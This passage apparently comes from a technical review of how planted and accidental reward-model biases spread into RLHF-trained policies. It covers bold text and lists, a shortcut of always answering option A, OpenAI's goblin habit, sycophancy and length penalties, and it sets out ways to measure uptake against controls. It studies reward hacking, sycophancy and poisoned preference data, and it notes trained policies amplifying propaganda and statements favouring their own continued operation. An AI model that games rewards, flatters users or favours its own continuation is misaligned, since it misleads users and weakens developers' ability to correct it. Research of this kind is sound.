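Format biases can grow much faster. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues first removed every example containing bold text or lists from a set of comparisons. They then added pairs in which the preferred response had bold text (0.7% of the data) or a list (1.4%). The resulting reward model preferred bold in 83% of matched pairs and lists in 80%. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy in three ways.

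| Policy | Bold | Rise in log-odds | Lists | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | – | 27.0% | – |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 2.5 | 44.8% | 0.8 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 4.4 | 46.9% | 0.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 4.6 | 55.6% | 1.2 |

Under iterative DPO, bold text and lists each gained between 26 and 29 percentage points, but the odds of bold text grew about a hundredfold and those of lists about threefold. Percentage points alone would make the policy's uptake of the two biases look about equal.

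The difference between the DPO runs fits the sampling argument. Offline DPO used five responses per prompt, all from the starting policy. If 0.37% of those responses contained bold text, fewer than 2% of prompts would have had a bold response, and further training couldn't add more. Iterative DPO sampled new responses in each of three rounds, so any increase in bold text gave the next round more examples. After one round, with 20,000 prompts, it used the planted formats about as often as offline DPO did after 60,000.

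Iterative DPO also replaced the reference policy after each round. In the ideal model, a round multiplies each response's probability by exp(λr), so three rounds have the same effect as one round at 3λ. The penalty limits only how far the policy moves within each round, and a KL measured from the latest reference would leave out most of the policy's movement over the whole run.

The table has no matched control, so it is uncertain how much of the rise came from the planted pairs. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues list another published model that started from the same checkpoint and went through iterative DPO, but with a reward model trained without their planted pairs. The resulting model used bold text in 41.5% of responses, more than any policy with the planted bias. Its reward model was trained on more data, so the comparison isn't exact, but ordinary preference data can produce a rise this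 large.

### Sudden onset and incomplete recovery

Training can also make a model follow a planted cue almost every time instead of doing the intended task. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained several models on them with GRPO. In the biased runs, the correct answer was always option A. On test questions with shuffled answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 99% of the time, compared with 33% after training on shuffled answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 26% to 94%, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

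This cue has no fixed b, because choosing A gains nothing on a question the policy would have answered correctly anyway. The incentive therefore shrinks as the policy gets better at mathematics, which may help explain why the larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model was also accurate and still adopted the shortcut.

Mishra and colleagues found that the time of onset varied across models and seeds, which makes average curves misleading. Suppose three seeds jump from 25% to 95% at steps 100, 200 and 300. Their average rises from 25% to 48%, 72% and then 95%, which looks gradual even though every run jumped. Plotting each seed separately avoids this. The answer format in these experiments also changed twice during training. The models first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed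 by a letter. A bend in the curve near one of these changes may therefore be unrelated to the dose.

They then continued training for 200 steps on shuffled answers. Some models quickly stopped favouring A, but others did not. On 50 general questions from outside mathematics, two of the Qwen 1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time. In the ideal model without a penalty, removing a bonus stops the trait's log-odds from growing but does not reduce them. With a penalty, the extra log-odds shrink by a factor of exp(−ηt/λ_max), which takes thousands of steps if λ_max is large. Training on shuffled answers counters the trait more strongly, because favouring A lowers the reward, but 200 steps were not always enough to remove it.

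### How long the bias acts

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) directly varied the length of exposure to altered answers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics solutions, then continued training with the final answers multiplied by 1.25 for questions about percentages, ratios or fractions. Accuracy on those questions fell from 67% to 11% after 1,000 steps and was about 6% after 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000. Accuracy on other questions fell only from 77% to about 70%.

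This plateau came early for reasons that don't apply to training against a reward model. The training was supervised, so every affected example supplied the wrong answer and the model never had to discover it by sampling. Accuracy was also close to zero, so it could hardly fall further. The training loss kept shrinking, from 0.055 at step 1,000 to 0.007 at step 8,000, so it would not have revealed the plateau.

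Their reinforcement learning results were less regular. They used PPO to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and then subtracted 1 from the reward at every time step. The true return fell by 36% after 250,000 steps of exposure, 38% after 500,000, 30% after 750,000 and 42% after a million. Subtracting a constant does harm here because a robot that stays upright longer is penalized more times. It would be harmless if all episodes had the same length.

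Zhang, Ren and colleagues compared these returns with the level before exposure, not with a clean run of the same length. That baseline is a problem when ordinary learning is still improving the policy, as was probably the case in their test on a walking robot. They reversed the sign of 30% of the advantages, and after a million steps the robot's return was 14.5% higher than before. A clean run of equal length would have shown how much improvement the bias had prevented.

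*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on how far GRPO ends up from the best achievable true reward when a model's biased predictions supply the training scores. One term in the bound shrinks geometrically with the number of steps, another depends on noise, and the last depends on the size of the bias but not on the number of steps. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss therefore can't keep growing forever. Longer training doesn't remove the bias term, but an upper bound doesn't prove that some loss must remain.

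### The goblins in ChatGPT

An accidental bias at OpenAI shows what step curves look like in a production system. From GPT-5.1 onward, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage playful language in the optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward favoured responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over responses to the same problem without those words.

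That percentage is a share of datasets, so it shows the direction of the bias but not its strength. It also comes from ordinary samples instead of matched pairs. Responses that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways, and the reward may partly reflect that playfulness.

OpenAI then tracked the words during training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. For rare words, equal proportional growth means nearly equal growth in log-odds, so almost all of the uptake, measured in log-odds, had transferred to responses without the prompt.

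The transfer would have been easy to miss if measured in percentage points. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. If both rates tripled and the rate with the Nerdy prompt rose from 1% to 3%, the rate without it would rise by less than 0.03 points. The case also shows that unrewarded prompts from the same run can't replace a separate control run, because subtracting their log-odds would have cancelled nearly all of the effect.

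Growth across releases is a different process from growth within a training run. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the word more common, the model's responses become supervised training data, and the next round of training starts from a model that already uses the word more. Suppose each reinforcement learning run triples the odds of the word. If the next model inherits the full increase, two runs multiply the odds by nine, even though uptake is no faster in the second run than in the first. Measuring the word's frequency in each release just before its reinforcement learning starts would separate the inherited increase from the new one.

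The production figures also depend on which settings people choose. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If the affected users' responses then looked like everyone else's, retiring the personality would by itself have removed about two-thirds of the mentions, without any retraining. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. OpenAI found many examples in GPT-5.5's supervised data, which fits the feedback loop, but it did not report a training run without them, which would show how much they contributed.

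### Sycophancy during RLHF

Sycophancy has the longest history of measurements across training. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained with RLHF tended to repeat users' stated views in multiple-choice tests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tracked several kinds of sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. Two kinds increased: shifting feedback on an argument toward the user's opinion of it, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem (mimicry). Training did not remove sycophancy, as it should have if the reward model had strongly penalized it.

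The same reward model could push a trait in opposite directions. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-N with an earlier Claude model, mimicry fell as N increased. The starting policy, the prompts and the optimization method all differed from the training run, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them reversed the effect. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so a high rate at the end of training doesn't measure uptake.

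Newer work on open models supports that distinction. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. In the largest rise after preference training, one model's agreement with users' opinions went from 81.8% to 93.5% during reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where no preference model supplied the reward.

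Those results compare whole stages, so they could miss a rise and fall within one. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested checkpoints at much closer intervals, 741 in all from 30 models. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than after a neutral remark. In one 7-billion-parameter model, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when instruction data entered a late phase of pretraining. Across models, the typical change from the base model to the final one was 0.11, in either direction.

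Average uptake can also stay flat while the set of affected questions changes a lot. Huang and Cai found that models trained differently from the same base gave way on different questions, even when they gave way about equally often overall. Plotting uptake separately for different groups of prompts would show such a change.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers also mixes how far a user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its original answer, and that training after pretraining mainly changes the second. For example, a claim that lowers an answer's log-odds by 2 reverses an answer held at log-odds of 1 but not one held at 3. A model that became more confident would therefore look less sycophantic, even if the user's opinion moved it just as far.

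None of these histories isolates the effect of a known reward bias. Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy as mostly observational, and the flat and falling results are observational too. A reward model that favours sycophancy could increase it while better factual knowledge reduces it, leaving the curve flat. Only a matched run without the bias could separate the two effects.

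## Testing whether the bias competes with the intended reward

A planted bias competes with the intended reward if the biased policy earns less gold reward than its unbiased control at the same KL divergence. The control is necessary because gold reward can rise throughout the biased run and still be lower than it would have been without the bias. The result also depends on whether the trait is more common in the starting policy's good responses, more common in its bad ones, or unrelated to quality.

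### What to expect at equal KL

One simple model covers all three cases. Suppose the trait is a matter of degree, such as how flattering a response is. Trait and gold reward both vary normally across the reference policy's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy reward is the gold reward plus b times the trait. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the ideal policy then shifts the average of each quantity by λ times its covariance with the proxy reward and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is λ²/2 times the variance of the proxy reward. Eliminating λ gives

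gain in gold reward = √(2 × KL) × correlation between gold and proxy reward,

where the correlation is the one among the reference policy's responses.

The table applies this at a KL divergence of 2 nats. The control optimizes the gold reward itself, the biased run has b = 0.5, and the reversed run has b = −0.5. All values are in standard deviations.

| Correlation of trait with gold reward | Gold gain, control | Gold gain, biased | Gold gain, reversed | Trait change, control | Trait change, biased |
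|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.00 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0 | +0.89 |
| +0.5 (correlated) | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.73 | +1.00 | +1.51 |
| −0.5 (opposed) | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.89 | −1.00 | 0 |

The biased policy loses some gold reward in every row, because training on the gold reward itself yields the most gold reward possible at a given KL. The loss is about 5% when the trait accompanies quality, 11% when it is independent and 13% when it is opposed. In the opposed case, gold reward falls from the start if the bonus is large enough (here, b above 2). For an all-or-nothing trait, this fall can be the temporary dip described earlier.

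The trait columns show why the control matters. When trait and quality are correlated, the trait spreads in the control too. When they are opposed, the biased policy's trait doesn't change, but the control's falls by one standard deviation. Uptake is therefore a full standard deviation, though a raw curve of the biased policy's trait would show none.

Comparing the biased run, which rewards the trait, with the reversed run, which penalizes it, shows how the trait relates to quality. If the trait is independent of quality, both runs lose the same amount of gold reward. A larger loss in the reversed run means the trait accompanies quality, and a larger loss in the biased run means the trait is opposed to it.

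Real controls are imperfect because the unbiased reward model also makes errors. If its score is the gold reward plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the control's gold reward rises by only 1.41 at a KL of 2 nats. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for a trait that has a correlation of 0.5 with the gold reward raises that gain to 1.51, because the trait carries information about quality that the noisy score lacks. A biased policy can therefore beat its control at equal KL, and the advantage might disappear with a better reward model.

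### A worked comparison

In the independent, all-or-nothing example from the logistic prediction, with σ = b = 1 and a starting rate of 5%, the biased policy gains 3.00 standard deviations of quality at 5.4 nats, 0.28 less than the control's 3.28 at the same KL. The control reaches a gain of 3.00 at 4.5 nats, and the difference of 0.87 nats is exactly the KL due to the increase in the trait's rate.

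The loss is different when the runs are matched in other ways. At equal λ, it is zero. At equal proxy reward, it is 0.46, because that much of the biased policy's reward comes from the bonus, while the same amount of the control's reward has to come from quality. At equal training steps, the loss has no fixed value, because the two policies may change at different speeds.

With a standard deviation of 1 within each policy, about 200 responses per policy would give an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.28. Error in the KL estimate is a bigger problem, because the control gains about 0.3 per nat near 5.4 nats. A 10% error in one run's KL would therefore change the estimated loss by 0.16, more than half of the 0.28. Both runs should use the same KL estimator and the same prompts. The control will rarely have a checkpoint at a matching KL, so its gold reward has to be interpolated, preferably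 against the distance d, because the ideal curve is a straight line in d.

Best-of-N makes the matching much easier, because for long text any two reward models at the same N are normally at equal KL.

Lamparth and colleagues ran such a comparison on length bias. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 807 school mathematics problems, and five reward models each picked one answer per problem. The researchers then removed the direction that separates long responses from short ones from each reward model's internal state and repeated the selection. The oldest reward model had the strongest length bias, with a correlation of 0.30 between score and length within prompts. Removing this direction raised its accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%. For the other four, the correlation was between -0.03 and 0.03, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

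This is direct evidence that a bias can compete with correctness, at a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats. But it comes from one reward model and a net change of about 29 problems, and the edit may have altered more than the length bias.

A second correction method subtracted a smooth curve fitted to score against length. On general prompts, this cut the average size of the length correlation across all responses from 0.32 to 0.04, so the bias appeared to be gone. But among responses to the same prompt, which best-of-N selects from, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On the mathematics problems, the correction lowered one reward model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

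### When the trait comes bundled with quality

Hahm and colleagues studied the correlated case in the most detail. They trained their starting policy to link "AI" with quality, using data in which the good responses used the word in every sentence after the first and the bad ones told users to do harmful things without any warning. The resulting policy therefore gave few good responses without the word. GPT-4.1 ranked four of the policy's responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and those with "AI" had an average rank of 1.73, against 2.59 for the rest.

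Hahm and colleagues trained the reward model on the best and worst response to each prompt. In 41.2% of these pairs, only the preferred response contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. The imbalance was similar when twenty people judged responses to 1,000 prompts, at 36.1% and 1.3%.

Under PPO, the policy's win rate against its starting version, as judged by GPT-4.1, increased as the keyword rate rose to 100%. DPO also raised the keyword rate to nearly 100%. For DPO and best-of-N, the keyword rate and the win rate rose together, with a perfect rank correlation.

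That joint rise doesn't rule out competition, because quality and the trait also rise together in the worked example, where quality ends up lower than it would without the bias. The reward scores are better evidence. Among the starting policy's own responses, those with "AI" scored 8.5 points higher on average than those without. In the matched pairs described earlier, the word added only 0.6 points. If the bonus was similar on the policy's own text, the word itself accounted for about 7% of the difference and better content for nearly all the rest. This is bundling, in which selecting better answers also selects the word because the same responses have both.

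The outside reward models, which made the keyword more common without favouring it, are an even clearer case. When the content was similar, one of them, Skywork, scored responses with "AI" 4.5 points lower than those without it, but among the starting policy's own responses it scored those with "AI" 31 points higher.

They also varied the strength of the correlation. In the weak version, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote bad responses to be only slightly better while adding the word "AI". In the resulting preference data, "AI" appeared only in the preferred response in 22.6% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 0.7%. Best-of-16 raised the keyword rate from 11.0% to 33.2%, an increase of 1.4 in log-odds. This is not far below the 1.8 in the original experiment, where the quality difference was much larger. A small quality difference can have a large effect because the labels don't record its size.

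In the version with negligible correlation, best-of-16 didn't raise the rate. The word appeared only in the rejected response in 9.2% of pairs and only in the preferred one in 5.7%, so nothing in the labels would train the reward model to favour it. The result shows that an accidental bias of this kind needs a correlation with quality. It is weak evidence about a planted bonus, which the experimenter adds regardless of the labels.

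The clean Qwen and Llama models described earlier, whose keyword rates rose only to 21.4% and 15.0% under PPO, provide a more direct test of a learned bonus. In their best-of-N control, which used an unbiased reward model, the keyword rate fell slightly as N grew from 4 to 16, from 15.6% to 13.4% for Qwen and from 17.6% to 14.8% for Llama. The keyword was therefore unrelated to quality or slightly negatively correlated with it.

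Competition is possible in the clean models, but the experiment can't detect it. The biased runs' win rates rose, and there was no unbiased PPO run to show whether they would have risen further without the bias. Hahm and colleagues also reported no KL values. Their PPO penalty coefficient was 0.001 (λ = 1,000), so the penalty probably did little to keep different runs at a similar distance from the reference policy.

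The choice of gold reward also limits what these results can show. Best-of-N amplified nine other bundled traits, including sexist and militarist propaganda, promotion of Tesla and Nike, and statements in favour of the model's own continued operation. GPT-4.1 preferred responses with these traits even though it was ranking for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the developer considers propaganda a serious harm, the win rate judged by GPT-4.1 could rise while the responses get worse by the developer's standards. In such cases the gold reward needs a separate measure of the harm.

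### Can training remove a bundled trait?

Hahm and colleagues retrained the reward model repeatedly. In each round they took the policy with the best win rate, sampled its responses to 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them and added the new pairs to the old data. They then trained a new reward model on all the data and restarted PPO from the original policy. The keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, but the win rate also improved more slowly.

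The new data diluted the bias but didn't contradict it. By the later rounds, the best policy used "AI" in nearly every response, so both responses in most new pairs contained the word. Such pairs rose from 3% to 65% of the data. Pairs in which only the preferred response contained the word fell from 41% to 17% of the data, but their number grew from about 2,100 to 2,600 because the dataset had tripled in size. When only one response in a pair contained "AI", that response was still preferred more than 99% of the time.

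Reward models designed to resist reward hacking gave a similar result. Hahm and colleagues trained three types on the biased data:

- *InfoRM* limits how much information about a response the reward model can use beyond what predicts the label.
- *WARM* averages the weights of several reward models.
- *RRM* adds comparisons in which the losing response comes from a different prompt.

With WARM, the keyword rate under PPO reached 1.0 and the win rate went above 0.9. With InfoRM and RRM, the keyword rate peaked at 0.59 and 0.67, but the win rate reached only 0.64 and 0.70.

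Hahm and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and quality, but it may partly reflect how far each policy moved. A run that stops early has both a low keyword rate and a low win rate, even if its reward model is just as biased. Under best-of-N, where equal N means equal KL, all three reward models gave nearly identical keyword rates and win rates. InfoRM scored the version with "AI" higher in 87% of matched pairs, compared with 77% for the ordinary reward model, so its slower uptake under PPO can't be due to a weaker bias toward the word.

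The starting policy makes some trade-off likely. If it almost never writes a good answer without "AI", training has little to reinforce when the reward model stops rewarding the word. A reversed run, which penalizes the word, would show how severe this is. If quality falls sharply at equal KL, the policy can't easily write good answers without the word. It also helps to check how many of the starting policy's best responses lack the word before attributing the trade-off to the reward model.

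### When removing one bias strengthens another

Penalizing a trait can also affect traits that no one targeted. To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy using GRPO and scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens of response. They ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02.

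| | Starting policy | No length penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

TriviaQA has open-ended factual questions, while MMLU is multiple choice. The policy's confidence is the probability it states for its own TriviaQA answer. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 53–58% without a length penalty and 29–52% with the largest one, so accuracy clearly fell, but by an uncertain amount. The results at 4 points are less conclusive. Training without a length penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, which suggests that the penalty is the cause.

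Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that reward models tend to favour confident answers and penalize hedging, and that a length penalty encourages the policy to drop its hedges. Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness, as the chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

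The evidence that optimization shifted toward confidence is weaker than the evidence of harm. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the length penalty and by 43 points with the largest one. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the policy's higher-scoring responses were the more confident ones, or whether the policy refused more questions. They also compared runs at 600 steps rather than at equal KL, so some of the difference may reflect how far each policy moved from its starting point.

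In the normal model, the side effect is another case of bundling. At a given λ, a length penalty of strength c changes the average of any other trait by −λc times that trait's covariance with length in the reference policy. The penalty therefore raises confidence if the reference policy's shorter responses tend to be more confident, and lowers accuracy if they tend to be less accurate. An experimenter can measure both covariances in the reference policy's responses before training.

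The same formula explains why tests of the reward model alone can't show whether a bias competes with quality. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by keeping the reward model, the correction and the test responses fixed while changing only the reference policy. With one reference policy, removing the bias raises the gold reward and leaves other unwanted traits alone. With others, removing it changes another trait, lowers the gold reward, or both. No score computed on the fixed test responses can distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true gold reward. The exception is when the test responses come from the reference policy and λ is known, because exponential reweighting then predicts the trained policy.

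For a planted-bias experiment, this means tracking a few traits besides the planted one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If one of these changes in the biased run but not in the control, that change may explain a loss of gold reward that would otherwise seem to be caused directly by the planted trait.

### Which reward the policy learns first

At equal KL, competition can also depend on timing. If the trait is much easier to learn than quality, most of the policy's early KL may come from learning the trait, and a short run will overstate the long-term loss of quality. The ideal policy doesn't depend on timing, because it is determined only by the rewards and the starting probabilities.

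Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, studied an early version of this question with GPT-2 and PPO. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the reward favoured positive text if the rating was above six and negative text otherwise. During training, the word "review" appeared whenever the rating was high, so the policy could earn full reward by following either the rating or the word. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal state to measure how easily it could detect each cue. Across several such tasks, the policy was more likely to rely on the intended cue when that cue was relatively easy to detect.

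Cruz and colleagues then added prompts where the misleading cue appeared alone. When the intended cue was easy to detect, the policy needed few or no such prompts to ignore the misleading one. They had to make up 5% of the data in the rating task and 50% in a harder task based on whitespace. The experiments measured which cue the final policy used, not which it learned first, and the cues were in the prompts rather than the responses. The researchers also discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither cue. The study is useful mainly as an early sign that a policy may not learn two cues equally even when they are rewarded equally.

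In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the length reward first, nearly reaching its maximum within about 100 steps. Correctness fell during that period and then recovered, so a run that ended at step 100 would have shown the competition between the two rewards at its worst.

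After GRPO training, the model's accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1% on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, but rose by 2.5 and 5 points on two easier benchmarks. Before training, over 90% of its AIME responses had exceeded the length limit. Averaging these benchmarks would hide the competition between the length reward and correctness, so it helps to measure gold reward separately on prompts where the trait is likely to lower it. Liu and colleagues had no run with the correctness reward alone, so the length reward could have reduced accuracy by more than these comparisons with the starting model suggest.

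Liu and colleagues weakened the easier reward, which was for length, in a 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the length limit by less than 1.5 points, and the share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. If a planted bias is easy to learn, halving b may therefore barely change the final trait rate, even if the rate changes a lot at smaller values of b.

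A reward's influence on GRPO's advantage also depends on how much the reward varies within a group. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. With σ = b = 1, the planted bonus has a correlation of 0.21 with the advantage when 5% of responses show the trait, and 0.45 when half do. Over the same range, the correlation for quality falls from 0.98 to 0.89. The square of the bonus's correlation equals the share of added KL given by the earlier budget formula.

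Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. After GRPO training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. GPT-4o-mini, which judged overall quality, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. Two other models also gained readability and lost accuracy, but the judge preferred their new translations, so a lower accuracy score isn't enough to show that the translations got worse overall.

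Scaling each reward separately before adding them reduced the problem. The Llama model's accuracy score was then 0.66, and the judge preferred its translations 69% of the time. Reports of planted-bias experiments have to include any such scaling, because it changes the effective strength of the bias. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) goes further and reduces a reward's weight as that reward's average nears the maximum. This reduction alone could make uptake appear to level off.

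When a bias opposes quality, its effect depends on the direction of its errors as well as their size. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers reduced final accuracy more than withholding reward from right ones. Missing rewards mainly weaken the push toward correct answers, while false rewards also push the policy toward incorrect ones. A bonus that mostly reaches bad responses is therefore likely to do more harm than an equal penalty on good ones.

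One way to test whether competition causes a loss in quality is to make the bonus conditional on quality. Liu and colleagues did this by giving the length reward only to correct answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, AIME accuracy after GRPO was 53.3% with the conditional reward, compared with 50.2% with the ordinary length reward and 55.4% for the starting model. The share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 2.1% with the ordinary reward to 29.2% with the conditional one. With their own method, which scales the two rewards separately, the same change raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%. A similar recovery in a planted-bias run would suggest that the policy had been earning the bonus at the expense of correct answers.

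## Varying the reward model's size, data and strength of bias

Less than 1% of a reward model's training comparisons can be enough to plant a bias in it. There is much less evidence on how the policy's uptake grows with the strength of the bias, and none of the studies cited here varied the reward model's size while keeping the planted bias fixed.

### Why size can work in both directions

A larger reward model usually predicts preferences better and makes fewer accidental errors, which is probably why Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked later and higher with larger proxies. But if experimenters plant a bias in the labels, learning that bias helps the model predict them, so a larger model may learn it more fully. A larger model could learn less of an accidental bias, such as a preference for a word that good answers happen to contain, because it may be better at separating the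 word from whatever made the answers good.

The reward model's size can also change uptake when b stays the same, if it changes the random error in the scores. Suppose each score in the logistic model contains a normally distributed random error unrelated to quality or the trait. At a given λ, the trait rate doesn't change, because the log-odds still rise by λb. But the policy also moves toward responses whose errors raise their scores, which adds λ²/2 nats times the variance of the errors to the KL divergence. At a given KL divergence, the policy therefore reaches a smaller λ and takes up less of the trait.

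The table shows calculated values for policies at a KL divergence of 5.4 nats, with σ = 1 and a starting rate of 5%. The full planted bias is b = 1.

| Reward model | Standard deviation of errors | b | Trait rate | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, learns half the bias | 1 | 0.5 | 14% | 2.3 |
| Small, learns all of it | 1 | 1 | 33% | 2.2 |
| Large, learns all of it | 0 | 1 | 51% | 3.0 |
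| Large, learns a quarter of it | 0 | 0.25 | 11% | 3.3 |

From the second row to the third, the bias stays the same but uptake at equal KL rises by 18 points, only because the policy uses less KL on errors. Quality rises too, so a better gold score from a larger reward model doesn't mean the policy has picked up less of the bias. Real small reward models may also compress their scores, because training to predict probabilities favours small gaps between scores when the right answer is unclear. Under a fixed penalty, compression has the same effect as a smaller λ.

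Most existing evidence on reward-model size concerns biases that nobody planted. In Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy tests, for example, the largest reward model favoured agreement about as often as the smallest, but these were public models that may have differed in more than size.

### How few biased comparisons are enough

Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on three data mixtures, with 0, 3 and 5% biased pairs, and used each model for best-of-N sampling. Amplification emerged at 5%, a share they found could match their original dataset. In 41% of the original pairs, the preferred response contained "AI" and the other did not, so raising the share of biased pairs beyond 5% seems to have added little. Three mixtures are too few to show whether there is a threshold between 3 and 5%, and Hahm and colleagues did not train policies against these reward models.

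Zhang, Xiong and colleagues needed even less for bold text (0.7% of comparisons), as did Chen and colleagues for meaningless sequences (1% of examples).

A simple calculation suggests why such small shares can be enough. Let f be the share of planted pairs, in which only the preferred response has the trait. Among the ordinary pairs, let the trait appear only in the preferred response in a share w of the whole dataset, and only in the rejected response equally often. If the responses are otherwise equally good, a reward model that fits the labels has

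b = ln[(f + w)/w] = ln(1 + f/w).

For a rare word that separates the responses in 1% of ordinary pairs, a planted share of 5% gives b = 2.4, and even 0.5% gives b = 0.7. For a list format that differs in 40% of ordinary pairs, a planted share of 5% gives only b = 0.2. The strength of the bias therefore depends on how much contrary evidence the ordinary data contains. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed all other examples of bold text and lists, and the sequences in the other experiment were random strings or unusual patterns, so w was close to zero in both. The formula then gives no finite value for b, which depends instead on regularization and on when training stops.

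For the same reason, adding clean comparisons would not reduce the bias much. Doubling the dataset with ordinary pairs would halve f but lower b for the rare word only from 2.4 to 1.8. By the law of Aouad and colleagues, it would not help quality much either. Adding comparisons in which the response with the trait loses would reduce the bias much more.

The formula overstates b when the planted pairs also differ in quality, because the reward model can then fit the labels using quality instead. In Hahm and colleagues' original data, pairs with "AI" only in the preferred response were about 340 times as common as pairs with "AI" only in the rejected one. The formula gives b = 5.8 for that ratio, but the measured gap in matched pairs was 0.6.

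Chen and colleagues compared low shares of marked documents (0.1, 0.5 and 1%). The shift in the policy's log-probabilities grew steadily with the share and was close to zero at 0.1%. They describe this as a threshold below which reinforcement learning doesn't transmit the signal. But they marked the same share of documents in the reward model's data and in the policy's training prompts, so a lower share also gave the policy fewer chances to earn the bonus. Each GRPO batch contained 32 responses, eight to a prompt, so a marked document would come up about once in 25 batches at 1% and once in 250 at 0.1%. Isolating the effect of the reward model's data would require training every policy on the same prompts.

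### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a language model and keeps some of that model's preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models using words that psychologists have rated for the values they express. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency (qualities such as competence and independence), while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion (warmth and cooperation).

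The difference remained when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the log-probabilities of the underlying language models. It also persisted when they changed the source and amount of preference data. Adding more preference data therefore can't be relied on to remove an inherited bias, at least in the range they tested.

The biased and control reward models in an uptake experiment therefore have to share a base model. Even then, results from different base models are hard to compare in percentage points. Suppose one base model gives warm responses a bonus of 0.3 and another penalizes them by 0.3, and an experimenter plants a further bonus of 0.5 in both. At λ = 3 and a starting rate of 5%, uptake against the matching control is 25 percentage points with the first base model and 7 with the second, although in log-odds it is 1.5 with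 both.

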